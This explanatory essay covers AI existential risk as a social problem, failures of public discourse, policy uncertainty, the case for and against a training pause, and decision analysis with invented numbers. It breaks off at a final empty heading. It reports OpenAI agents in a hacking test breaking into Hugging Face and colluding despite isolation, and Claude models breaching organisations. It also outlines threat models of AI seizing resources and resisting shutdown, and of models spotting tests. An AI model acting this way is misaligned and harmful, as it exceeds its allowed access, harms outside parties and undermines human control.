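# Debating AI risk when nobody yet knows the right policy

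## How AI risk became a social problem, and how talk about it can fail

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm. The term covers both everyday fraud and catastrophes that may never happen. In one type of fraud, a swindler uses a cheap program to copy a young woman's voice, then calls her parents and begs for bail money. At the other extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. For example, a company could build a system that is able to improve its own design. While pursuing a goal its makers specified badly, the system could gain control of money, computers and factories, and by the time they tried to shut it down, they would no longer be able to.

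Nobody doubts that the fraud occurs, but people disagree about whether the catastrophe can happen, how likely it is, how soon it might come, and what any law or treaty would do about it. Those who fear AI, those who build it, and those who must govern it disagree with one another and among themselves. Some critics also say that talk of extinction draws effort away from harms that are already happening.

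Two people who quote different probabilities of "existential catastrophe" may be talking about different events, because writers disagree about what "existential" covers. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey for AI researchers, restrict the word to extinction because people can more easily agree on what extinction is and that it would be bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises more recent scenarios that involve no single disaster, in which people gradually hand over economic, cultural and political decisions to AI systems until institutions no longer serve human interests and nobody can reverse the process.

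### What makes a danger a social problem

A danger can exist for decades before a society does anything about it. Sociologists explain this delay by distinguishing a condition from how the public treats it. Lumen Learning's textbook definition says a social problem must harm large numbers of people (the objective part) and be generally recognised as needing to be addressed (the subjective part). Existential risk from AI fits this definition awkwardly because the objective part is still a forecast. There are no victims to count, so people who want action must persuade others that there could be some in the future.

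Herbert Blumer (1971), in *Social Problems as Collective Behavior*, focused almost entirely on the subjective part. He argued that a social problem is the product of collective definition and develops in stages. People begin to notice a condition; respectable institutions accept it as a legitimate topic; supporters and opponents mobilise; officials adopt a plan; and the people who carry out the plan change it. A problem can stall at any stage. Blumer was explaining what makes a society act, and harm alone is often not enough. His account doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary.

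Sociologists call the work of pushing a condition along this path claims-making, and those who do it compete for public attention. Hilgartner and Bosk's *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) treats that attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can hold, so a new problem usually gets in by displacing another. Attention in one arena also brings attention in others, as when a hearing produces headlines that lead to another hearing. A problem needs drama to compete in these arenas, and drama wears off, so promoters keep redefining the problem to make it fresh. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting ranking, in which a few problems have celebrity status, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and the majority are on the margins.

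Global warming is an example of this mechanism. Scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the summer of 1988, when people could connect them to extraordinary heat and drought. The issue later lost much of its prominence.

That loss follows a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), in which public attention to a domestic problem moves through five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise what a fix would cost and whose benefits it would take away. In the fourth stage, interest declines. Finally, the problem enters a long period of little attention, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs adds that the last stage is better than the first because the agencies and programmes set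 up during the excitement usually outlive it.

The stages are a rough guide. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review the attempts to test them, and critics object that Downs posits too many stages and neglects how new institutions can sustain attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the theory on American government and found that official activity peaks when public concern is greatest or immediately afterward. A campaigner who starts working out a proposal when the public becomes alarmed may therefore finish it too late.

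### From the open letter to the autumn of 2026

For most of its history, AI risk was in the first stage. In 1951, Alan Turing was already writing about machines taking control. Yet as late as 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They partly blamed a culture in which computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their inventions might do.

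Two short documents made AI risk a more respectable subject in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories went on training. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Blumer's terms this was legitimation, after which a politician could raise the risk of extinction without seeming eccentric. The signatories could agree partly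 because the statement contained no policy, whereas the letter, which proposed a pause, divided people at once.

As AI drew more attention, people gave more competing accounts of what it is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It found three ongoing disputes: how developers make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Much like people outside the field, the professionals also struggled to keep pace with events and to explain their work to friends and family.

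In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of hacking skill (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Neither episode was a catastrophe, but both gave the public what the warnings of 2023 had lacked, an actual incident with a named victim or a count of victims.

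On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that those building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people; Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* counted more than 125 million views, which can include several by the same person. Coxon spoke as an insider, and Mint reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of advertising a powerful product, which is the usual suspicion about talk of doom.

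The coverage blurred his claims. Fortune's headline said three years at "the lab" had alarmed him, but he had split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, yet he told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors; he was worried about the pressure to do so later. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. When he said that OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders "entirely of their own accord", he left out that they were taking a hacking test at the time.

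Coxon's statement about what AI builders believe is hearsay about colleagues, and no survey accompanied it. But one senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put his own estimate of AI killing everyone at above 10 per cent within the next decade, a longer period than "by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people.

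Politicians and executives responded quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September. By 14 September President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, September 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Two weeks later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 5 October the New York City Council heard testimony on AI risk from the laboratories and from employees who had recently left.

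This looks like the alarm of Downs's second stage without the confidence that society can fix the problem quickly, since some of the people raising the alarm say that nobody knows how. It is hard to tell whether attention will last. Downs listed the features of problems that fade: most people do not suffer from them directly, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they stop being exciting. AI risk has the first two, given how many people use AI products and how much money depends on them. But the technology keeps changing and may keep causing incidents. Its makers are also conspicuous, and Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs, notes that the public can press for change more easily when it can blame a small group, as it blames the fossil fuel industry for climate change, than when the fault is spread through society.

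### How discussion breaks down

Attention to AI risk is of little use if people discuss the risk badly. Critch and Krueger go further and count poor discussion among the causes of danger. They sort their scenarios into two tiers, the first of which covers events that would directly lead to extinction. In each of these, somebody releases a system that humanity cannot stop and whose effects it cannot survive. The makers may have failed to recognise the system's power or misalignment, or may have lost control of it before release; there may have been no single maker; or somebody may have released it knowingly. The second tier covers social conditions that make such a release more likely. These include competitive races between developers and what Critch and Krueger call discourse impairment, the failure of people and institutions to assess the risk together because they cannot talk about it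 properly.

A team that has never heard a serious argument about how its system might go wrong is less likely to look for the fault, and a government that has heard only caricatures is less likely to make the team look. Critch and Krueger say that poor discussion leads groups to make worse decisions and deprives individuals of the chance to correct their own judgment in conversation. With most technologies, an accident would make up for this by forcing everyone to talk. After an extinction no one would be left to learn from it, so the discussion has to work beforehand. This is an argument without measurements, and Critch and Krueger do not estimate how much danger bad discussion adds. They say their twenty-nine directions for technical research contain no remedy for it, though social science might.

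Jedlička reaches a similar conclusion from sociology. He complains that scenarios of gradual catastrophe show societies sliding towards ruin without meaningful opposition, when in reality people interpret what happens to them, organise and fight back. If he is right, how people talk about AI affects what happens.

Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which the talk can go wrong.

**Alarmism** is warning of a danger more strongly, more certainly or more often than the evidence allows. If too many warnings turn out to have been unreasonable, listeners stop believing the next one. Predictions that name a date are a clear example of this risk. According to International Business Times, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He said "could", but if things are still under control when 2028 begins, many people will remember it as a failed prediction.

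**Politicisation** happens when a view on an issue becomes a mark of party or group membership. Critch and Krueger's example is climate change in the United States, where a person's party has become a good predictor of their beliefs about the climate. In 2020 they wrote that the same might one day happen to AI. A president who makes a slogan of rejecting guardrails brings that closer, but his signing of the accord a fortnight later shows that the parties had not yet taken fixed positions.

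**Secrecy** arises because some knowledge, which researchers call an information hazard, is dangerous to spread. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Publishing the details would help the amateur, but withholding them would prevent outside scientists from checking the claim, and the public would have to trust a company with an interest in the matter. Critch and Krueger worry specifically about researchers who stop sharing safety work with each other because they fear what might leak.

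**Association with science fiction** makes the subject entertaining and so easy to dismiss. Most people first came across the idea of machines destroying humanity in a film, and Critch and Krueger think that sensational press coverage has put some academics off the topic. The association also goes out of date quickly. Coxon points out in Mint that models able to recognise when researchers are testing them once seemed like science fiction and are now a routine part of the work.

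Trying not to sound alarmist can lead people to understate a risk. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid looking alarmist. Coxon accuses AI executives of doing the same by choosing phrases that "sound sensible" in the press while admitting fear in private. This is why Critch and Krueger want someone to track whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly, and whether public and expert opinion match.

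Their list leaves out avoidance, which belongs beside the other four. Avoidance is turning away from a danger one has reason to believe in, by not learning, thinking or talking about it. Downs saw it when public interest in a problem fades. As people realize the cost of a solution, he wrote, some feel threatened by thinking about the problem and "suppress such thoughts". Avoidance is a different obstacle from disbelief, because a more convincing argument would not much help someone who is already convinced. A civil servant, for example, may read Coxon's posts, find them credible, think that nothing in her work could make any difference, and close the page.

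## Working out why the right policy is not known

If the civil servant who closed the page had read on and asked what her department should do, she would have found several confident answers that contradict one another, and many people saying that nobody knows. Those people are usually talking about four unknowns at once: what AI will be able to do and when; how likely it is to do great harm, and how; what a given policy would cause once firms, rival states and enforcers respond to it; and which trade-offs people should accept. Answering one of these questions would not answer the others.

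### Four kinds of ignorance

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2030 vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, concludes that progress could plausibly stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Descriptions of current AI also go out of date. The review used evidence published before December 2025 and found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

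Even if we knew exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030, we would not know whether they would cause a catastrophe. One possible catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for this to happen. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The tendency is particularly hard to predict. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Experts disagree about what such results mean for far more capable systems. Some consider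 human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A government could settle both of those matters and still pass a law that fails. Some current rules apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because lawmakers needed a measurable sign of capability. But developers have since found that models also perform better when they use more computing power to work on an answer. A model trained below the threshold may now do what once required a model above it, even if nobody tried to evade the rule. Competitors also respond, so a firm that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

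The results of a policy are also hard to learn from. In an essay reposted in *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a policymaker who does everything the experts ask. If she succeeds, she has averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of, and she can hardly tell whether her policy did any good.

People can also agree on all the facts and still want different things. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argues that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, by contrast, thinks it is sensible to delay the benefits of AI slightly to avoid even a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of humanity's future.

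No experiment could settle this, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a one-year delay removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average. Suppose also that AI would cut the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths by 1 per cent, so a year's delay means 600,000 more deaths. Counting only these lives, the one-year delay is slightly better than no delay, but a two-year delay that reduced the risk by the same amount would be worse. Someone who also counts all the future generations lost to extinction would accept a delay of centuries, while someone who thinks a government owes more to patients who are already ill than to people who may never exist might accept no delay.

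Research can narrow the first three kinds of ignorance. Forecasters can check their predictions against what happens, laboratories can study how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being monitored, and governments can compare places with different rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to report more, so that researchers have information to study. Bengio made a similar case to Canadian members of parliament, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that "nobody has a crystal ball", so public policy should invest in reducing the uncertainty while avoiding catastrophic outcomes.

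When a policy involves a trade-off, researchers can count the lives on each side, but their research can't determine what risk of extinction is acceptable to save those lives. At present developers often decide, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. Scientists have no special authority to decide either. The Singapore document acknowledges that much of the world is absent from its discussion, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

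### The evidence dilemma and its older form

Policymakers may not be able to wait for research to reduce the uncertainty, because AI may change faster than researchers can study it. For example, the first full edition of the safety report was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it was published in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* admitting that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. He wrote that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. The report's leaders later published an update between editions, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that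 a single annual report could not keep up.

The 2026 edition calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may suffer the harm first. A bad early law is hard to undo because firms build compliance departments around it, officials defend it, and legislators believe they have dealt with the subject.

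David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and added that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). His example was the car. Manufacturers could easily have altered its design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, industries and daily habits depended on the car.

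In the evidence dilemma, the danger of waiting is the harm that happens in the meantime, whereas in Collingridge's it is losing the ability to steer the technology because vested interests have formed around it. AI seems to be in his early and late stages at once. Nobody can yet predict the effects of the newest models, but at least 700 million people already use leading systems every week, and companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres.

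Industrial democracies have often controlled the risks of new technology despite Collingridge's dilemma, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that examines several decades of environmental and safety regulation. They did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes. They also succeeded with civil aviation and nuclear power, where failures are complex and rare, because a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. They struggled with newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and widespread, loosely defined technologies.

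AI has features of both groups. Fraud with a copied voice is still fraud, which police and banks already understand. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, happens at a few companies with very large data centres, so it is more like nuclear power than the internet. But loss of control would be a new way of causing harm, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them. According to the article, regulators usually lagged behind and then caught up, but this counts as success only if the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible. Extinction would fail this condition because it is irreversible by definition.

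### Why existing law offers little evidence yet

AI laws are too new to show whether the places that have already acted are safer. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to the journalist Joana Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

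The Commission's first formal step was to request information. Such requests come before formal proceedings. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since.

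Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

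Waiting will provide only some of the missing evidence. A few years of enforcement could show whether companies file honest reports, fix faults sooner or move their work elsewhere, but it would provide very little evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and that a law halves it. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 90 per cent likely without the law and 95 per cent likely with it, so such a decade would be far from proving either that the law worked or that it was unnecessary.

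Civil aviation deals with the same difficulty by recording failures that killed nobody. AI regulators could also learn from near misses if they heard about them. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on whether current safety practices work remains limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. The most useful thing the new laws produce early on may therefore be information, even if their effect on safety stays unclear for years.

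### What a pause would have to get right

A pause in frontier training shows why a policy's effects are hard to predict. In such a pause, developers would stop training models more capable than the best existing ones. The open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Even if AI is dangerous, it doesn't directly follow that developers should pause, because the result also depends on the answers to at least five other questions.

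| Question | The pause helps if | The pause backfires if |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops? | All leading developers stop, in China as well as the United States, and inspectors can check | Only the careful ones stop, and less careful ones take the lead |
| What do they stop? | The rule covers every important way of making models more capable | Developers turn to methods outside the rule, where officials see less |
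| What happens meanwhile? | Researchers learn to find and correct dangerous behaviour in existing models | Safety research stalls because it needs newer models to study |
| How does it end? | Developers resume in small steps and test each one | They use saved-up chips and ideas to make one large jump |
| Who runs it? | A body with limited powers that others can hold to account | One institution gains control of advanced AI and nobody can resist it |

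There is some evidence on the first two rows. The laboratories kept training models after the 2023 letter, so a request alone is unlikely to stop them. Bengio and colleagues add that countries may be reluctant to adopt measures that slow development if they think others are not doing the same. They also report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after a model's initial training. A pause covering only initial training would let much of this progress continue.

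The evidence is mixed on how useful the extra time from a pause would be. Researchers still have work to do on existing models, since they cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. But some of the most worrying behaviour, such as recognising a test, became common only as models grew more capable, so a pause in 2022 would have given researchers less of it to examine. The concern that capabilities would jump when a pause ended rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. That danger would be smaller if the pause also limited chip production.

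In early 2024, Hyperdimensional raised the point about who runs the pause. The only AI catastrophe it found remotely plausible was one in which research took place inside a central institution, protected from the market, while nobody else had powerful AI to fight back with. This argument depends on the market making AI safer, since customers will not trust their money or reputation to an unreliable product. It holds where the customer suffers the harm but is weaker where strangers do, as with the victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a market failure.

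A pause would also have to withstand legal challenges. Rinehart complains that a symposium on pausing AI at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum for people concerned with such risks, did not discuss the legal basis for a pause. He thinks all AI regulation in the United States raises problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If he is right, Congress could pass a pause and courts could block it before it had any effect.

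Multiplying these doubts together makes a poor argument against a pause. An opponent might assume, for illustration, that each of the table's five rows has a 70 per cent chance of turning out well and that the rows are independent, in which case all five would turn out well only 17 per cent of the time. But the rows are not independent, since a treaty strong enough to put inspectors in data centres could probably control chips as well. A pause that falls short on one row may also still be useful, though less so. And the same arithmetic applies to carrying on without a pause, which is safe only if several other things go well.

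### Three groups who say the answer is known

Some well-informed people reject the claim that nobody knows the right policy. Each of the three positions below leads to a definite policy because it treats one of the open questions as settled.

**An international halt.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, so they cannot choose those goals precisely or check them. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, but the goals behind it may lead to different behaviour once the system has new options, as happened with the coin. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the system off, and a system far more capable than humanity would succeed in securing both.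 Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would not survive the first accident with such a system. Since one developer anywhere could cause that accident, they conclude that a national ban can't solve the problem and governments must stop development together.

Critics often attack a weaker version of the argument. Hyperdimensional objects that high intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate, but as the reader quoted earlier replied, the worry is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and also have faulty or harmful goals. Others reject the premise that it is nearly certain that nobody could learn to control such a system before building one, or stop it afterwards. The coin experiment shows that wrong goals can arise, but not that they would survive every later attempt to detect and correct them. A halt might still be wise if disaster were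 much less likely. That argument needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, but one can make it without claiming to know what would happen.

**Resilience.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. New methods can be invented quickly, but organisations take years to turn them into products, learn to rely on them and rearrange their work, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to respond. Intelligence alone doesn't give a system power either, because people decide what it can access. Since safeguards inside the model can't prevent every misuse, they argue that society should strengthen defences elsewhere, such as email filters, software security and public health. These measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Restricting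 AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

This position is the most modest of the three because it requires knowing only which kind of policy holds up when forecasts fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the 2026 safety report, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement on extinction, so people who have read the evidence are on both sides of the dispute. Opponents reject the premise that society will have time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any slow process of adoption had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a flaw in a test environment is an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. The incident fits both readings, so a better test would be whether attacks of this kind become rarer as companies get better at isolating their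 test environments.

**Winning the race.** If advanced AI gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage, a democracy that slows down may hand that advantage to the Chinese government. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes this argument most fully, and the White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. A state might also hide a training run or the theft of a rival's model. On this view, a lead also helps with safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months when its systems start to look dangerous without losing its lead, which a country two months ahead cannot do.

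Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that the winner would control what it had built. They think the AI would win and both countries would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a finish line, because the advantage goes to the country that uses AI well, which may not be the one that invents it first. Supporters of an agreement reject a third premise, that China would refuse to stop or would cheat undetected.

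Governments can test that last premise more easily than the others, by proposing inspections and seeing who accepts them. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Three civil-society groups have also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. If China refused a serious offer of mutual inspection, the case for racing would be stronger. If both sides admitted inspectors who could find hidden training runs, that case would lose the premise that makes slowing down look like surrender.

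## Arguing for a policy without claiming to know it is right

A legislator may have to vote on an AI bill years before anyone learns whether China would let inspectors into its data centres. She can still argue for her vote honestly by listing the policies she considered and the states the world might be in, estimating the loss from each policy in each state, and saying what would change her mind and when she will reopen the question. Her opponents can then challenge a particular estimate, which is more useful than challenging her motives.

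### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The legislator has three options: add no new rules, require tests and let a regulator stop any model that fails, or pause frontier training. The danger from AI is either small or large, and she doesn't know which. She gives each outcome a loss, in arbitrary units, that includes both harm from AI and benefits that people miss because of the policy.

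| Policy | Loss if the danger is small | Loss if the danger is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Mandatory tests | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Pause | 20 | 10 | 20 |

She assigns tests a loss of 5 in the safe world, because they delay useful products a little, and 40 in the dangerous one, because they would miss some dangerous models. A pause has a loss of 20 in the safe world, where it delays many benefits for no gain. Its loss is lower in the dangerous world because she assumes many of those benefits would never have arrived there.

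Let p be the chance that the danger is large. The expected loss of each policy is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each state is:

- carry on: 100p
- tests: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p
- pause: 20(1 − p) + 10p = 20 − 10p

Carrying on and tests are equally good when 100p = 5 + 35p, which gives p = 5/65, or 7.7 per cent. Tests and a pause are equally good when 5 + 35p = 20 − 10p, which gives p = 15/45, or 33 per cent. So carrying on is best when p is below 7.7 per cent, tests are best between 7.7 and 33 per cent, and a pause is best above 33 per cent.

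If one of her colleagues puts the chance of large danger at 10 per cent and another puts it at 30, both should still vote for tests, which have an expected loss of 8.5 for the first and 15.5 for the second. A third colleague, at 40 per cent, is closer to the second than the first is, yet should vote for a pause. Two people should vote differently only if a threshold at which the best policy changes lies between their estimates.

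People who refuse to put any number on p can compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have. If the danger is small, carrying on is best, and the regrets are 0 for carrying on, 5 for tests and 20 for a pause. If the danger is large, a pause is best, with a loss of 10, and the regrets are 90 for carrying on, 30 for tests and 0 for a pause. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore chooses the pause, whose regret is at most 20.

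This rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't use probabilities, so it favours the pause even if the chance of large danger is one in a thousand. Its answer can also depend on options that hardly anyone would choose. For example, a fourth policy might subsidise faster development, gaining 15 if the danger is small and losing 150 if it is large. Adding this policy raises the pause's largest regret to 35, because a country that paused when the danger was small would also have missed the subsidy's gain. The largest regret for tests stays at 30, so the rule now favours tests. Anyone who argues from regret should be ready to explain why the list includes these options and not others.

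Now suppose the legislator learns that a pause would be hard to lift, so that in the safe world people would wait much longer for useful AI. She raises the pause's loss there from 20 to 40. The pause's expected loss becomes 40 − 30p, which is lower than that of tests only when p is above 35/65, or 54 per cent. Its largest regret also becomes 40, so tests are now the better choice under the regret rule. The colleague who puts p at 40 per cent should change his vote to tests, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

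Doubts about whether a pause would work can matter even more. If the loss from a pause in the safe world is again 20, but only the careful developers would stop, the loss in the dangerous world might rise from 10 to 50. Tests would then be better than a pause in both worlds, so even someone certain that the danger is large should prefer tests. Beliefs about what a policy would do can matter as much as beliefs about the danger, so asking panel members only for their probability of catastrophe will miss much of what they disagree about.

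The losses also depend on moral judgments, such as how much weight to give people not yet born, and the legislator should state hers.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before we can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price proposes a principle for deciding which dangers belong in such a table. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings of AI doomsday.

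His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Low temperatures the night before had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned his managers six months earlier of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

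Price follows the philosopher Heather Douglas in arguing that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack patient home, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. When the risk is human extinction, Price argues, those who want to set the worry aside have far more to prove than those who raise it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude comparison for the highest risk we might accept.

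The obvious objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can justify banning anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. The worked example has the same weakness. If the loss from carrying on in the dangerous world is a million instead of 100, carrying on stops being the best policy once the chance of large danger reaches about 1 in 200,000. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, complains in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that the people who want a pause are also the ones who say how large the loss would be.

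Price replies that anyone applying the principle in practice has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are very far from tiny. His second point is a good answer for now. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a probability of more than 10 per cent, and people act on risks that high in ordinary life. But this answer works only as long as someone with relevant expertise supports such estimates, and other experts reject them.

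A government that accepts Price's principle still has to choose a policy. In the version of the example with a loss of a million, it should stop carrying on once the probability of catastrophe reaches 1 in 200,000, but the threshold between tests and a pause stays at 33 per cent because the losses under those two policies haven't changed. If tests would let through part of the larger catastrophe, their loss would rise too and the threshold would fall. Boisjoly had an easier choice to recommend. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm, he had good reason to think it would help, and everyone would have known when the wait was over. Nobody can say any of this as confidently about a pause in AI development.

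### How much evidence a policy needs

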